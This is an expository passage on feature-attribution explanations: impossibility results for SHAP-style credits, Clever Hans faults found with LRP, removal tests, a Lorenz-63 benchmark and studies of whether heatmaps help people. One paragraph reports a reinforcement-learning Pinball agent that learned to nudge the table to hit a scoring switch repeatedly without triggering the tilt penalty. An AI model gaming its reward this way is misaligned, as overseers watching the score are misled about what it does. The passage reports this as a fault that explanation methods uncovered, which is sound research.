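Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that people rarely use explanations only to learn about the model. Suppose a hiring model gives credit to an applicant's sex. The model may be favouring one sex, or it may be correcting another input for a difference between the sexes that is unrelated to job performance. An auditor should judge these cases very differently, but the credit can be the same in both. Similarly, a model that predicts a disease from blood pressure may use age only to allow for the normal rise in blood pressure with age. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowledge of how the data arose. None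 of the expansions around a root point uses that knowledge unless the root itself comes from data.

Statistical association is too strict as a general criterion for importance, though. If the target is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, the two coins together determine the target, but neither is associated with it alone, so both would count as unimportant under this criterion. Wilming and colleagues call their definition tentative and leave nonlinear problems with interacting inputs to future work.

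### Guessing how the model will respond

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and colleagues, proves that credits from any complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can be no better than random guesses for inferring how the output would change if an input changed. A positive credit from such a method is therefore not a reliable sign that raising the input would raise the output, although people often read it that way.

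Two networks with one input are enough to see why:

f(x) = max(0, x)

g(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1.5)

The networks f and g both output 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 2. Since there is only one input, conservation requires it to receive a credit of 2 in both networks at x = 2. But raising x slightly from there increases f at a rate of 1 and decreases g at a rate of 2. Someone who sees only the credit must make the same guess about the direction of change for both networks, so exactly one guess will be right. Over many such pairs, their success rates at recognising increases and at recognising decreases add up to 100 per cent, the same as for tossing a coin.

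The theorem requires a model class flexible enough to behave differently near the input than further away, as ReLU networks can. It also requires that the question concern the area around the input and that the reference lie at least partly outside that area. Under these conditions, the credits reflect the overall change from the reference but do not determine the local behaviour.

This limitation does not apply to linear models, because their slopes are the same everywhere. It also does not apply to the gradient for very small changes, because the gradient measures exactly the response in question, though it is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest testing the model directly by running it repeatedly on changed inputs. For someone who wants to know what would alter a decision, this may be simpler and more reliable than a heatmap.

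If the expansion stays inside one linear region, an analyst who knows the root can also recover the slope by dividing each credit by the difference between the input and the root in that coordinate. For the running network with the root (0.4, 0.8), this gives 4.8/1.6 = 3 and 0.2/0.2 = 1, the gradient at (2, 1). For g, the root in the same region as x = 2 is x = 3. The credit is again 2, but the difference is −1, so the slope is −2. These slopes are valid only up to the edge of the region, which is usually very close to the input in a trained image classifier.

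The theorem describes the worst case, and networks trained on real data may be more predictable than f and g. It also does not show that the credits are wrong, because they are meant to divide up the output's value, not to predict changes in it. The danger in practice is that a reader may use a heatmap to predict such changes, and the heatmap contains no warning against this.

### The horse and the source tag

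Despite these limits, credits have helped researchers find faults that accuracy scores didn't reveal. The best-known case is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unconscious cues. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used LRP to examine two image classifiers with excellent accuracy on the standard PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset. One was a fine-tuned deep network, and the other was an older kind of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise the statistics of small image patches.

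For pictures of horses, the deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the pictures had a tag naming the source. Nobody had noticed this pattern in the collection of 9,963 images. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older classifier's "horse" score fell sharply and the deep network's barely changed. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

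The heatmap suggested that the classifier responded to the tag, and the edited pictures confirmed it. Editing alone would not have ruled out that the tag was a suppressor, because adding or removing a suppressor also changes the output. The tags' distinctive appearance on horse pictures ruled that out. The exact size of the credits did not matter, since any method that placed enough credit on the corner would have prompted the same experiments.

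Checking heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, which shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and groups similar ones. For the older classifier's horse pictures, it produced four groups: horses with riders, tags on upright pictures, tags on wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. It also revealed a fault in the deep network, which was using the padding added at the edges of aeroplane pictures to make them square. A manual inspection of heatmaps from all 20 classes had missed this. The padding was usually plain blue, because aeroplanes tend to appear against the sky. Changing the kind of padding strongly affected the network's output.

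They also examined a network that played the video game Pinball better than people do. After long training, its heatmaps no longer highlighted the flippers. The network had learned to nudge the table so that the ball repeatedly passed over a scoring switch, without triggering the penalty for tilting. Someone looking only at the score would not have known that the network had stopped playing in the usual way.

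*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) applies BiLRP to the same problem in models trained without labels. These models have no class score to decompose, so BiLRP identifies which pairs of features make two images similar.

### Removing pixels

Most numerical comparisons of heatmaps are removal tests, such as the ones PatternAttribution and AttnLRP did well on. These tests run the original network, so they provide evidence that cannot come from conservation.

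However, removal tests use only the order of the credits. All five divisions in this section's first table rank x₁ above x₂, so a test that sets inputs to zero would remove x₁ first in every case. The output would fall from 5 to 0 each time, and all five divisions would get the same score. The test could not detect that one method gives x₂ no credit and another gives it 44 per cent of the output.

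Removing an input also means choosing a reference value to replace it, and the resulting input may be unlike any the network has seen. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* points out that weather variables are physically linked, so changing one alone may produce an impossible atmosphere, and suggests changing coherent groups of variables together. Retraining the network after each removal, as Janizek and colleagues did, addresses the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but the test then measures what a new network can learn from the remaining data.

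Suppressors pass a removal test because removing them makes the predictions worse. In the example from Wilming and colleagues, the suppressor gets an importance of 0.25 and the informative input gets 1.02. Whether this is an error depends on whether the explanation is supposed to describe the model or the data. Haufe and colleagues (2026) add that different removal tests rank the methods differently, so a developer could choose the test that favours a new method.

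### A system with known equations

The Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations for a simplified flow of heated fluid, allows a different kind of check. Because the equations are known, one can calculate how the true future state depends on each present variable. In the geoscience paper, a ReLU network with three hidden layers was trained to forecast the system's state a quarter of a time unit ahead, and its forecasts explained 99.99 per cent of the variance.

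The paper put these true slopes into the formulas for the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients to get a physical reference for each. It then compared these references with the network's own slopes and credits at 500 points. Except for one LRP rule, credit sizes correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, but only at 0.19 to 0.33 with references of a different kind. So gradient × input is a poor estimate of integrated gradients even when the network has learned the system well.

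Credits from the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 had a correlation of 0.68 with gradient × input, compared with 0.95 for LRP-ε and LRP-γ, even though the paper used the αβ-rule in only one layer. This rule discards negative contributions, but the balance between positive and negative influences matters in a forecast.

A high correlation with the matching reference shows that the network has learned slopes like those of the real system. It doesn't show that the formula is the right way to divide a forecast, because the same formula produced both sets of numbers.

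The credits were furthest from their references inside the two lobes, where the forecasts were most accurate, and closer in the unstable zone between the lobes, where the forecasts were worse. The paper's explanation is that small errors grow slowly inside a lobe, so a network can forecast well there even if it has learned the wrong dependence on its inputs. As with the horse pictures, the credits revealed a fault that could not be seen from the network's accuracy.

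For real weather models, the true equations are not available in this form, but a conventional physical model can take their place. The same paper describes a comparison by Tian and colleagues (2026), who calculated the slopes of GraphCast, a neural network for weather forecasting. GraphCast was about ten times as sensitive to moisture as a conventional model, and it lacked the expected dependence on upstream conditions.

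### Whether heatmaps help people

An accurate heatmap could still fail to help anyone understand the model. Controlled studies test this by comparing how well people perform a task with the model's prediction and an explanation, with the prediction alone, and with no help. According to Haufe and colleagues, a growing number of studies find no link between providing explanations and how well the person and model perform together. Some also found that when people used an AI system's explanations to predict how well it would perform, their predictions did not correlate with its actual performance. In work by Bansal and colleagues, people tended to accept the system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

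These studies cover explanations in general, so they are only indirect evidence about Taylor credits. Predicting when a model will be right is also a different task from predicting how it will respond to a changed input. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to expect people who see only the credits to do poorly at the second task. A fairer study would also show them the reference, or let them edit the input and watch the output, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag.

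Human judgement is an unreliable check on a heatmap. Wilming and colleagues describe a pathologist who looks for familiar patterns in the heatmap of a tissue sample and ignores unfamiliar ones. The pathologist might then reject a correct explanation because it highlights something medicine has not yet recognised, or accept an incorrect one because it matches expectations.

The heatmap may also depend on the training run. *Signal or noise* trained networks on the same electrocardiograms from different random starting weights. All of them classified well, but the average correlation between their heatmaps was only 0.52. For normal heart rhythm, where few parts of the trace should matter, the correlation was 0.57. Networks with similar accuracy can compute different functions, so each heatmap may accurately describe its own network. A doctor who hopes to learn about the heart from one heatmap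 would need to check whether its pattern recurs in those of the other networks.
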